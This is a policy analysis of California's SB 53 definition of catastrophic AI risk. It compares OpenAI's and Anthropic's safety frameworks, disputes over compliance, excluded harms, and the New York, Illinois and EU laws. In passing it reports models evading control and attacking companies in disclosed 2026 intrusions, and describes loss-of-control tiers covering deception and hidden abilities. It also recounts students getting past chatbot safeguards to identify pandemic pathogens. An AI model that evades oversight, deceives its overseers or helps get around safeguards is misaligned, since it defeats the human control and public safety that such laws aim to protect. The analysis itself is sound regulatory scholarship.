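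Anthropic also keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. Cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons appear only in the compliance framework.

The act requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, and Anthropic has designated only its compliance framework as that document. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would therefore probably not violate that requirement. It could still violate the ban on misleading statements if it had claimed to be keeping the promise.

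Outsiders cannot fully trace how Anthropic's compliance framework has changed. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal. Readers therefore have no official copies of those texts to check the changelog against.

### Listed conduct without a test

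The table compares the conduct in the act with the two companies' categories. The last two rows list risks that the companies assess but the act does not name.

| Conduct or risk | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Tiers for biological and chemical threats, but none specific to radiological or nuclear ones | CBRN category, plus voluntary thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
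| Unsupervised cyberattack | Cyber tiers | Cyber category |
| Unsupervised murder or assault | Named under loss of control, but **no tier mentions it** | **No category of its own** |
| Unsupervised extortion or theft | Named under loss of control, but **no tier mentions it** | **No category of its own** |
| Evading control | Loss-of-control tiers, mostly exploratory | Sabotage and loss-of-control category |
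| Harmful manipulation (not in the act) | Category without developed tiers | Category added by July 2026 |
| Automated AI research (not in the act) | Part of loss of control | Threshold in the voluntary policy |

OpenAI copies the four crimes almost word for word into its description of loss of control, but its tiers measure general autonomy and the ability to deceive. The closest they come to theft is a Tier 3 example of a model that can "acquire resources" against active countermeasures.

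One broad capability threshold can cover several crimes, but loss of control is a poor category for some of them. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to defraud companies by impersonating their executives, then leaves it alone for a month. The agent's thefts can count under the act because it is unsupervised. But because it is obeying the criminal, it does not need to hide anything from them or evade monitoring of its reasoning, the abilities that distinguish OpenAI's higher loss-of-control tiers. The cyber tiers would cover an agent that stole by hacking, but this agent can steal by persuasion alone.

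Anthropic's categories have the same problem. Sabotage and loss of control could cover an agent that steals against its user's wishes, but they do not naturally cover one that steals at the user's request.

Harmful manipulation, such as interfering in an election, falls outside the act's list. If a model persuaded someone to release a chemical weapon, the weapons clause would apply only if the model had also given expert-level help with the weapon. Automated AI research is a different kind of addition because its main danger is indirect. A model that speeds up AI development might soon lead to another that can evade control.

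### Google, Meta and xAI

The policies that the other three companies published in 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, differed widely. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so it did not address models evading control.

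xAI divided its Risk Management Framework into malicious use and loss of control, and set numerical targets. One was for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as weapons. A numerical target is easy to check but can be far removed from the statutory question. A model that answered 1 in 25 such questions would meet it, yet a user who made 50 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

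All five companies have since published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The industry's categories have also converged somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most developers' frameworks focus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and that several developers added harmful manipulation or misalignment in 2025. Companies still define their tiers differently, test at different intervals and leave different safety margins below their thresholds, so "Tier 2" at one company is not comparable with a similar label at another.

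### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons, but not the threshold for novel weapons. Both thresholds come from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

A developer may treat a model as having reached a threshold without having found that it has. Anthropic first applied its stricter weapons safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI describes the same practice in its own framework. This caution makes sense when tests are imprecise, but a model's classification alone then does not show how much help the model can give.

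The label is still relevant to several parts of the statutory definition. Help that lets someone make a known chemical or biological weapon is probably expert-level, because it would normally have to come from a specialist. A chemical or biological attack could seriously injure more than 50 people. A developer that has applied safeguards against a danger can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

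The remaining questions are whether the risk is material and whether the model would contribute enough to it. An uplift trial could help answer both. If a developer cannot rule out that its model would make a mass-casualty attack substantially more likely, the risk may be material even without proof that the model has this ability, because the possible harm is so large. Such a model probably poses a catastrophic risk under the act before safeguards are taken into account. That conclusion would be weaker if the developer had applied the label purely as a precaution and its tests showed that the model gave little real help.

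Opus 5.5 stayed below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but this makes little difference to the analysis. The act does not distinguish between new and known weapons, and a known nerve agent can injure 80 people. The result is relevant to how bad the worst case could be, which affects whether the risk is material. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, so a result from September is not directly comparable with one from the previous year.

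### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a model at this level can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. The Preparedness Framework's April 2025 definition of Critical is almost identical to the Frontier Governance Framework's definition of Tier 3 for cyber offense.

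The Critical rating is closer to the act's wording than Anthropic's weapons thresholds. It concerns attacks without human intervention, which matches the act's requirement that nobody meaningfully supervises the model. It also refers to well-defended targets, whereas the simulated networks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests had no active defenders. OpenAI's rating would make it very difficult for the company to argue that an unsupervised attack by Astra was unforeseeable.

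The definition of Critical does not specify how much damage an attack would cause, so a developer would still have to consider which systems the model could reach and whether an attack on them could exceed the harm threshold. An attack by a model that can break into many well-defended critical systems very probably could. The rating is therefore strong evidence that Astra, without safeguards, poses a catastrophic risk.

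That conclusion does not make the release unlawful, because OpenAI's framework permits deployment if the company considers the risk remaining after safeguards acceptable. The rating describes what the model can do but not how well the safeguards work, which is harder for outsiders to judge.

A model can also pose a catastrophic risk without reaching Critical. Tier 2 includes models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which might include a hospital network or a cryptocurrency exchange.

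### Disputes over whether OpenAI followed its own rules

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

The Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

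OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that the model did not demonstrate such autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had supported SB 1047, wrote that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI could not prove its point, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

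If OpenAI read its policy correctly, it had no duty to apply the safeguards. If it misread the policy, a clarification in a safety report would not have helped much, because a company changes its framework by publishing a modified version with a justification. The act's protection for reasonable, good-faith statements would not clearly help either, because it covers what a developer says about risk and compliance, and the alleged violation was a failure to act.

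The September dispute concerned the newer framework. Forlini reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released since May. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the act during the year. It objected in particular to the lack of an assessment of loss of control, which is not a category in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI had used similar language when it published the newer framework.

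That reply understates the newer document's legal role, because OpenAI designates it as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53. The document does leave OpenAI some room, since it promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI could also point out that the Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, which the newer framework treats as part of loss of control.

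But OpenAI also commits to reviewing the tiers in each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and to documenting the results in its transparency report, which the act requires to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If OpenAI reviewed Astra's loss-of-control tier but left out the result, the report was probably incomplete. If it never reviewed the tier, it probably did not follow its framework.

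The complaint is much weaker for cyber offense. Readers get nearly the same information from Astra's Critical rating as they would from a Tier 3 rating, so the missing label looks like a technical fault.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of December 2026, neither dispute had led to a known ruling or penalty under SB 53.

### What independent reviewers found

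Outside reviewers have found similar vagueness across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria shortly before SB 53 took effect. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. SB 53 also leaves "material" undefined, so a reader may not find in either the statute or the frameworks how likely a disaster must be before a company has to act.

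Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, they typically described open research directions instead of working mitigations. This is a serious weakness under SB 53 because evading control is one of only three kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar judgement in July 2026, finding that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. It praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but recommended that the company reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

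GovAI, a research organisation, was more sympathetic to that version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. SB 53 gives companies another reason to be honest about their constraints, since an unrealistic promise in a company's official framework can lead to a penalty. Companies' public promises then become more accurate, but possibly weaker.

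When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that the law would ensure safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". To test how quietly developers change such commitments, Zhu traced 710 of them through successive versions of companies' main safety policies and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified the important changes.

The companies' accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes (95% interval 59 to 69%). The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard that credits a company for naming the general area of a change. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less open about these. Under the stricter standard, they failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

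These figures come mainly from voluntary policies such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, so they do not measure compliance with SB 53. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the narrow interval suggests.

The study nevertheless identifies a gap in the act. A developer must publish a justification with a revised framework, but the justification does not have to list the changes. A company could justify a revision as "reflecting improved testing methods" without mentioning that it had dropped a commitment to outside testing. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for its voluntary policy, which suggests that this would take little work.

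## What the definition leaves out, and the dispute over its breadth

SB 53 requires developers to assess only risks that meet every part of its definition. Some harms fall outside it because they involve none of the listed conduct, however many people they hurt. Others are too small or too spread out to meet the threshold, or come from models trained with too little computing power. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

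### Harms that involve no listed conduct

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in September 2025 using three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from widespread reliance on AI models, and include job losses and the concentration of the industry in a few companies. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers some malicious use and some malfunctions, but no systemic risks.

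The definition also omits discrimination. If a bank used a frontier model to rank loan applications and the model marked down thousands of qualified Black applicants, the bank might break civil rights law. But the model would not have injured anyone, damaged property or done anything the act lists.

The definition excludes political manipulation for the same reasons, since a model that changed the result of an election would not thereby kill anyone or destroy any property. The committee still discussed the subject at length. It pointed out that deepfakes had already been used in attempts to influence elections, and cited research finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, particularly when they have personal information about the person they are talking to.

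Wages lost to automation can easily exceed $1 billion. If a model replaced 20,000 workers who each earned $60,000, they would lose $1.2 billion a year in pay. But future wages are not property the model has damaged, and replacing a worker is not one of the four crimes listed in the definition.

Failures in hospitals and power grids, by contrast, can kill enough people to meet the threshold. In August 2003, a software bug disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, so the operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. If a frontier model monitoring a grid made a similar mistake, and 60 people died because their medical equipment lost power, the deaths would exceed the threshold. But the definition would still exclude the incident, because the model would not have helped with a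 weapon, attacked anything or evaded anyone's control, and its mistake would not amount to murder.

The committee also warned that if many hospitals or banks rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model can affect all of those institutions at once. This danger comes specifically from large general-purpose models, so its omission from the definition is harder to explain than that of older problems such as biased lending.

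The Legislature could bring some of these failures into the definition by adding manslaughter or gross negligence to the list of crimes. Discrimination, manipulation and job losses would still fall outside it because they also do not meet the harm threshold.

### Harms that are too small or too spread out

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. One death is far below the definition's threshold. Even 60 similar deaths would probably not meet it, because the harm must come from a single incident and these deaths would follow from 60 separate conversations. Encouraging a suicide is also not on the definition's list of conduct. In California it is a separate crime under section 401 of the Penal Code and is not normally murder.

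Another California law, SB 243, addresses part of this problem. Since January 2026, it has required companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

Voice-cloning scams are closer to the definition because it lists theft by false pretense. But a scammer usually directs the model, and each victim loses far less than $1 billion. Deepfake pornography can badly hurt the person it depicts, but it involves neither the listed conduct nor harm on the required scale.

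A developer that knows its model harms many people every week may therefore have no duty to mention those harms in a summary of catastrophic risk. Other laws may still make the company liable.

### Models below the computing threshold

A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model, so it cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the main definition, even if it can guide someone through making a nerve agent. Some of the committee's examples of the dangers of AI involve systems that the act does not cover. In one, researchers altered a drug-discovery system in 2022 to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. A specialised system like that is probably not even a foundation model, because its builders did not design it for general use.

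In another example, from 2023, students at MIT used chatbots to look for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour, they got past the safeguards and identified four. The leading chatbots at the time had probably been trained with less than 10^26 operations.

The committee also named R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a frontier model. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training R1's base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. So unless R1's later training used vastly more computing power, it is not a frontier model under the act.

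The gap could widen as training becomes more efficient. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The act counts computing power that a developer uses to modify an existing foundation model, but a distilled model may be a new model with its own, much smaller total. Arguably, that total should include the computing power used to generate the large model's answers, since the act does not limit the total to the kinds of training it names.

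In his SB 1047 veto message, which the committee reproduced, Governor Newsom warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still covers only large models. The Legislature's findings leave smaller models to a possible later law. According to AGORA's copy, the act encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models but does not require it.

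### Lawful activity of the federal government

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" depends on whose activity creates the risk. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon must still assess what its other customers might do with the same model. The exclusion does not mention state, local or foreign governments, so a foreign army's use of a model can create a catastrophic risk.

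Constitutional law partly explains the exclusion, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. But California could probably have required a private company to assess the risks of supplying a federal agency, so the exclusion seems broader than the Constitution requires.

The act does not specify which law makes an activity "lawful". Suppose US Cyber Command sends an AI agent into a hostile country's military network, lets it work unsupervised and expects more than $1 billion in damage. The operation would almost certainly break the other country's law. If "lawful" included foreign law, the exclusion would hardly ever apply to such operations, so the better reading is that "lawful" means lawful under US law.

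The exclusion should not cover everything that follows from such an operation. In 2017, hackers leaked EternalBlue, an attack tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and others used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. If criminals stole the agent in this example and attacked a bank with it, their activity would create the risk. The exclusion also should not apply if the agent ignored an order to stop and spread to civilian hospitals, because a model that disobeys the government is hardly carrying out the government's activity. A developer could still argue that these risks come from a lawful operation.

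The exclusion for federal activity does not cover unlawful acts. If an agency sent the same agent into an American company's network without legal authority, the risk could count as catastrophic. A developer must assess risks in advance, but a court might take years to decide whether an operation was lawful. Courts usually presume that officials act properly, and a developer could reasonably do the same. That presumption would be harder to defend if the agency had already told the developer about a plainly illegal plan.

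Much unlawful government conduct would fall outside the definition anyway. If an agency used a model to spy illegally on millions of people, the spying itself would not injure anyone or damage their property.

The exclusion for federal activity also does not cover a contractor's commercial work. A defence company might use a frontier model to find weaknesses in foreign networks for the Air Force and sell the same hacking agent to private clients. Those sales are not federal activity, even though the company has a federal contract. The Air Force work is less clear because a private company does it, but it should count as federal activity if the Air Force controls what the company does, since the government often acts through contractors.

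### Conflicts with federal contracts

Under section 5(d) of the act, a frontier developer's contract with a federal body prevails where it "strictly conflicts" with the act. The exclusion for lawful activity determines which risks count, whereas this clause can suspend a developer's duties, so a contract could excuse a developer from reporting a risk that still meets the definition.

"Strictly" suggests that a conflict counts only if the company cannot obey both the contract and the act. If a contract forbids the company to disclose test results for a classified version of its model, the company can leave those results out of its reports, but it must still report on the commercial version. A contract that only encourages discretion does not create a strict conflict.

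The clause probably matters most for reports to the state. Developers can already redact published documents to protect national security, but AGORA's copy contains no similar power to redact incident reports or the confidential summaries of internal risk.

The clause covers only contracts between the government and the developer. If an agency buys access to a model through a cloud company, the confidentiality terms in that contract would not excuse the developer. The act also does not require the contract to predate the duty. A developer could therefore ask a friendly agency for a confidentiality term that would block an awkward disclosure, though a court might doubt that the term was genuine.

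The two provisions could conflict in the example of the unlawful attack on an American company. The risk would count as catastrophic because the operation was unlawful, but a secrecy term in the contract might stop the developer from reporting it. The developer's best option would be to challenge the term, since courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that conceals a crime.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

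New York originally chose a different definition. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered any crime by an unsupervised AI model that involved intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which could have included manslaughter.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version both lowered New York's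 casualty figure and shortened its list of crimes.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois does not require frameworks or audits until 2028.

The table compares the three state laws with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The state entries come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

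| Law or code | Models covered | Harm threshold | Listed conduct or risks | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
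| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| EU code of practice | Models with "systemic risk", by default from 10^25 operations | No casualty or dollar figure | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, plus other risks the developer identifies | No equivalent list |

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's version "virtually identical" to the other two but includes fraud in its list of crimes. The Illinois act, like California's, covers fraud only as "theft by false pretense", so a fraud that tricks someone into signing a bad contract, without taking any property, might not qualify.

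California and New York differ more on who must apply the definition. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a public research consortium. California has no such exemption, so a private university with enough revenue would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

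All three states exclude lawful federal activity, but New York has no equivalent of California's clause on federal contracts, and neither did an earlier version of the Illinois bill. A federal contract could still override these states' laws under ordinary constitutional rules, but a developer would have to make that argument without a statutory clause to rely on.

### The wider European approach

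The EU code takes a broader view of risk than SB 53. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it as a voluntary way for companies to meet the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four specified risks and must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

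Under the code, a developer might have to consider a model that spreads political lies or contributes to a blackout. The code's cyber category covers attacks whether or not a human supervises them. But a company has more room to decide that a risk is not systemic, because the code sets no numerical threshold like 50 people or $1 billion.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems such as a hospital's finished diagnostic product. Other parts of EU law cover those systems.

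European rules can also affect what companies publish in California. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation because it serves both SB 53 and the EU code. It is unclear whether OpenAI would violate SB 53 if it broke a promise in that document about election interference. The act punishes a large developer that fails to comply with its "frontier AI framework", but defines that term as protocols for catastrophic risks. OpenAI could argue that its promise about elections is therefore not part of the framework. The Attorney General could reply that the company designated the whole document as its framework. The wording of the framework definition seems to favor OpenAI, so companies may be able to address risks beyond the act's definition of catastrophic risk without making every extra promise enforceable.

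### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of SB 53 wanted a law for the most severe risks and the most powerful models. The Legislature's findings refer to "the very most advanced" AI systems and mention sparing smaller companies that are behind the frontier. Anthropic argued in its letter of support, which the Assembly committee reproduced, that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

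The best argument for a narrow definition is that catastrophes leave little chance to learn from mistakes. If a hiring tool discriminates, its victims can sue, and regulators can correct the problem before it affects later applicants, but nobody can correct a pandemic this way. It therefore makes sense to require advance assessments for disasters and to rely more on ordinary law for smaller harms.

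Developers also know more than outsiders about the dangers on the list. A journalist can test a public chatbot for political bias, but usually only the developer can find out whether an unreleased model can run a cyberattack by itself. A disclosure law is most useful where outsiders cannot get the information any other way. A longer list of risks might also make the important results harder to find in a report that covers subjects as different as copyright and nerve agents.

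These arguments justify a high harm threshold better than they justify the list of conduct. If a model's mistake causes a grid failure that kills 60 people, the harm is as severe and irreversible as that of a cyberattack that kills 60, and the developer may be the only one who knows how often the model makes that mistake. Defenders could answer that the grid operator is better placed to prevent the failure because it decides what the model controls and whether a person checks its work. That is a good reason to regulate the operator, but the developer may still have useful information to disclose.

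### The case for a wider one

The main argument against the definition is that it leaves out harms that are already happening, so the act concentrates on the risks with the weakest evidence. The committee wrote that bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and job displacement had caused real-world harm, but described loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors as less established.

The contrast was sharper in 2025 than it is now. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that models can evade control and attack real companies, though they did not show harm on a catastrophic scale. Evidence of such harm would come only from the kind of disaster the law is supposed to help prevent.

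Another reply is that developers may not be best placed to manage some of these risks. Discrimination, for example, depends heavily on how a bank or employer uses a model, and the developer may not know about that use. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, criticising it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. Laws aimed at banks, employers and hospitals can take those circumstances into account. Harms that are already happening are therefore a strong reason to pass other laws, but a weaker reason to include every harm in this definition.

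That reply does not work for cyberattacks directed by humans, which can be just as severe as unsupervised ones. The same companies build the models, and much of the same testing measures both dangers. OpenAI's framework and the EU code already cover models that help human attackers. Adding expert-level help with cyberattacks to the definition would therefore require little new research from companies that already do this work.

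The main drawback would be that more models would pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but SB 53 would not forbid companies to release them. This proposal has the strongest case of all those for widening the definition. Adding severe failures in critical infrastructure has the second strongest, although developers would find it harder to test for mistakes in systems that other companies operate.

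### Industry objections

Some opponents thought even the narrowed bill went too far. The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and TechNet opposed it unless legislators made further changes.

These three groups' complaints about the revenue test and subjective wording are consistent if the groups wanted a law that covered fewer kinds of danger but treated all developers of dangerous models alike. The complaints seem to conflict because dropping the revenue test would have extended the main duties to smaller companies.

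The groups' best argument is that the law attaches penalties to vague terms, so a company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for misjudging what belonged in a document. They called this excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Legislators did not add such a period. The good-faith defence is not a substitute, because it protects statements but does not excuse a missing document.

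A counterargument is that the penalty is small for the companies that face it. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The penalty must also depend on the violation's severity, so a minor mistake about an unclear term should cost a company little, although several violations could add up.

Official guidance would address the complaint about vagueness better than a narrower definition, because the word "material" would be just as unclear if the act covered only biological weapons.

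### Who can change the definition

The Department of Technology's yearly review covers "frontier model" and the two developer terms, but not "catastrophic risk". But if the Legislature lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations on the department's advice, the definition of catastrophic risk could cover many more models without any change to its wording. The committee expected that the department might also recommend criteria based on what models can do.

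But no change to those three terms could add manslaughter, political manipulation or human-directed cyberattacks to the definition. Nothing forbids the department from mentioning such gaps in its report, but only the Legislature can fill them.

New York and Illinois assigned the task more broadly. New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report, starting in 2028, that includes any updates it recommends to the law, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same starting in 2029. Either agency could recommend changing the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office can also adopt rules to implement the state's law, which might let it explain terms such as "serious injury", though it could not rewrite them.

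SB 53 leaves California cities some room to regulate AI. Section 5(f) overrides local laws adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could still pass a law on AI in hiring, because discrimination is outside the definition. It might argue that it can regulate a developer's precautions against human-directed hacking for the same reason. If the Legislature widened the definition, cities could therefore regulate less.

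A wider definition in California would also end the close match among the three states' laws unless New York and Illinois made the same change. Developers would then have to assess the broader set of risks only for California, though most would probably write a single framework that satisfied the strictest state.
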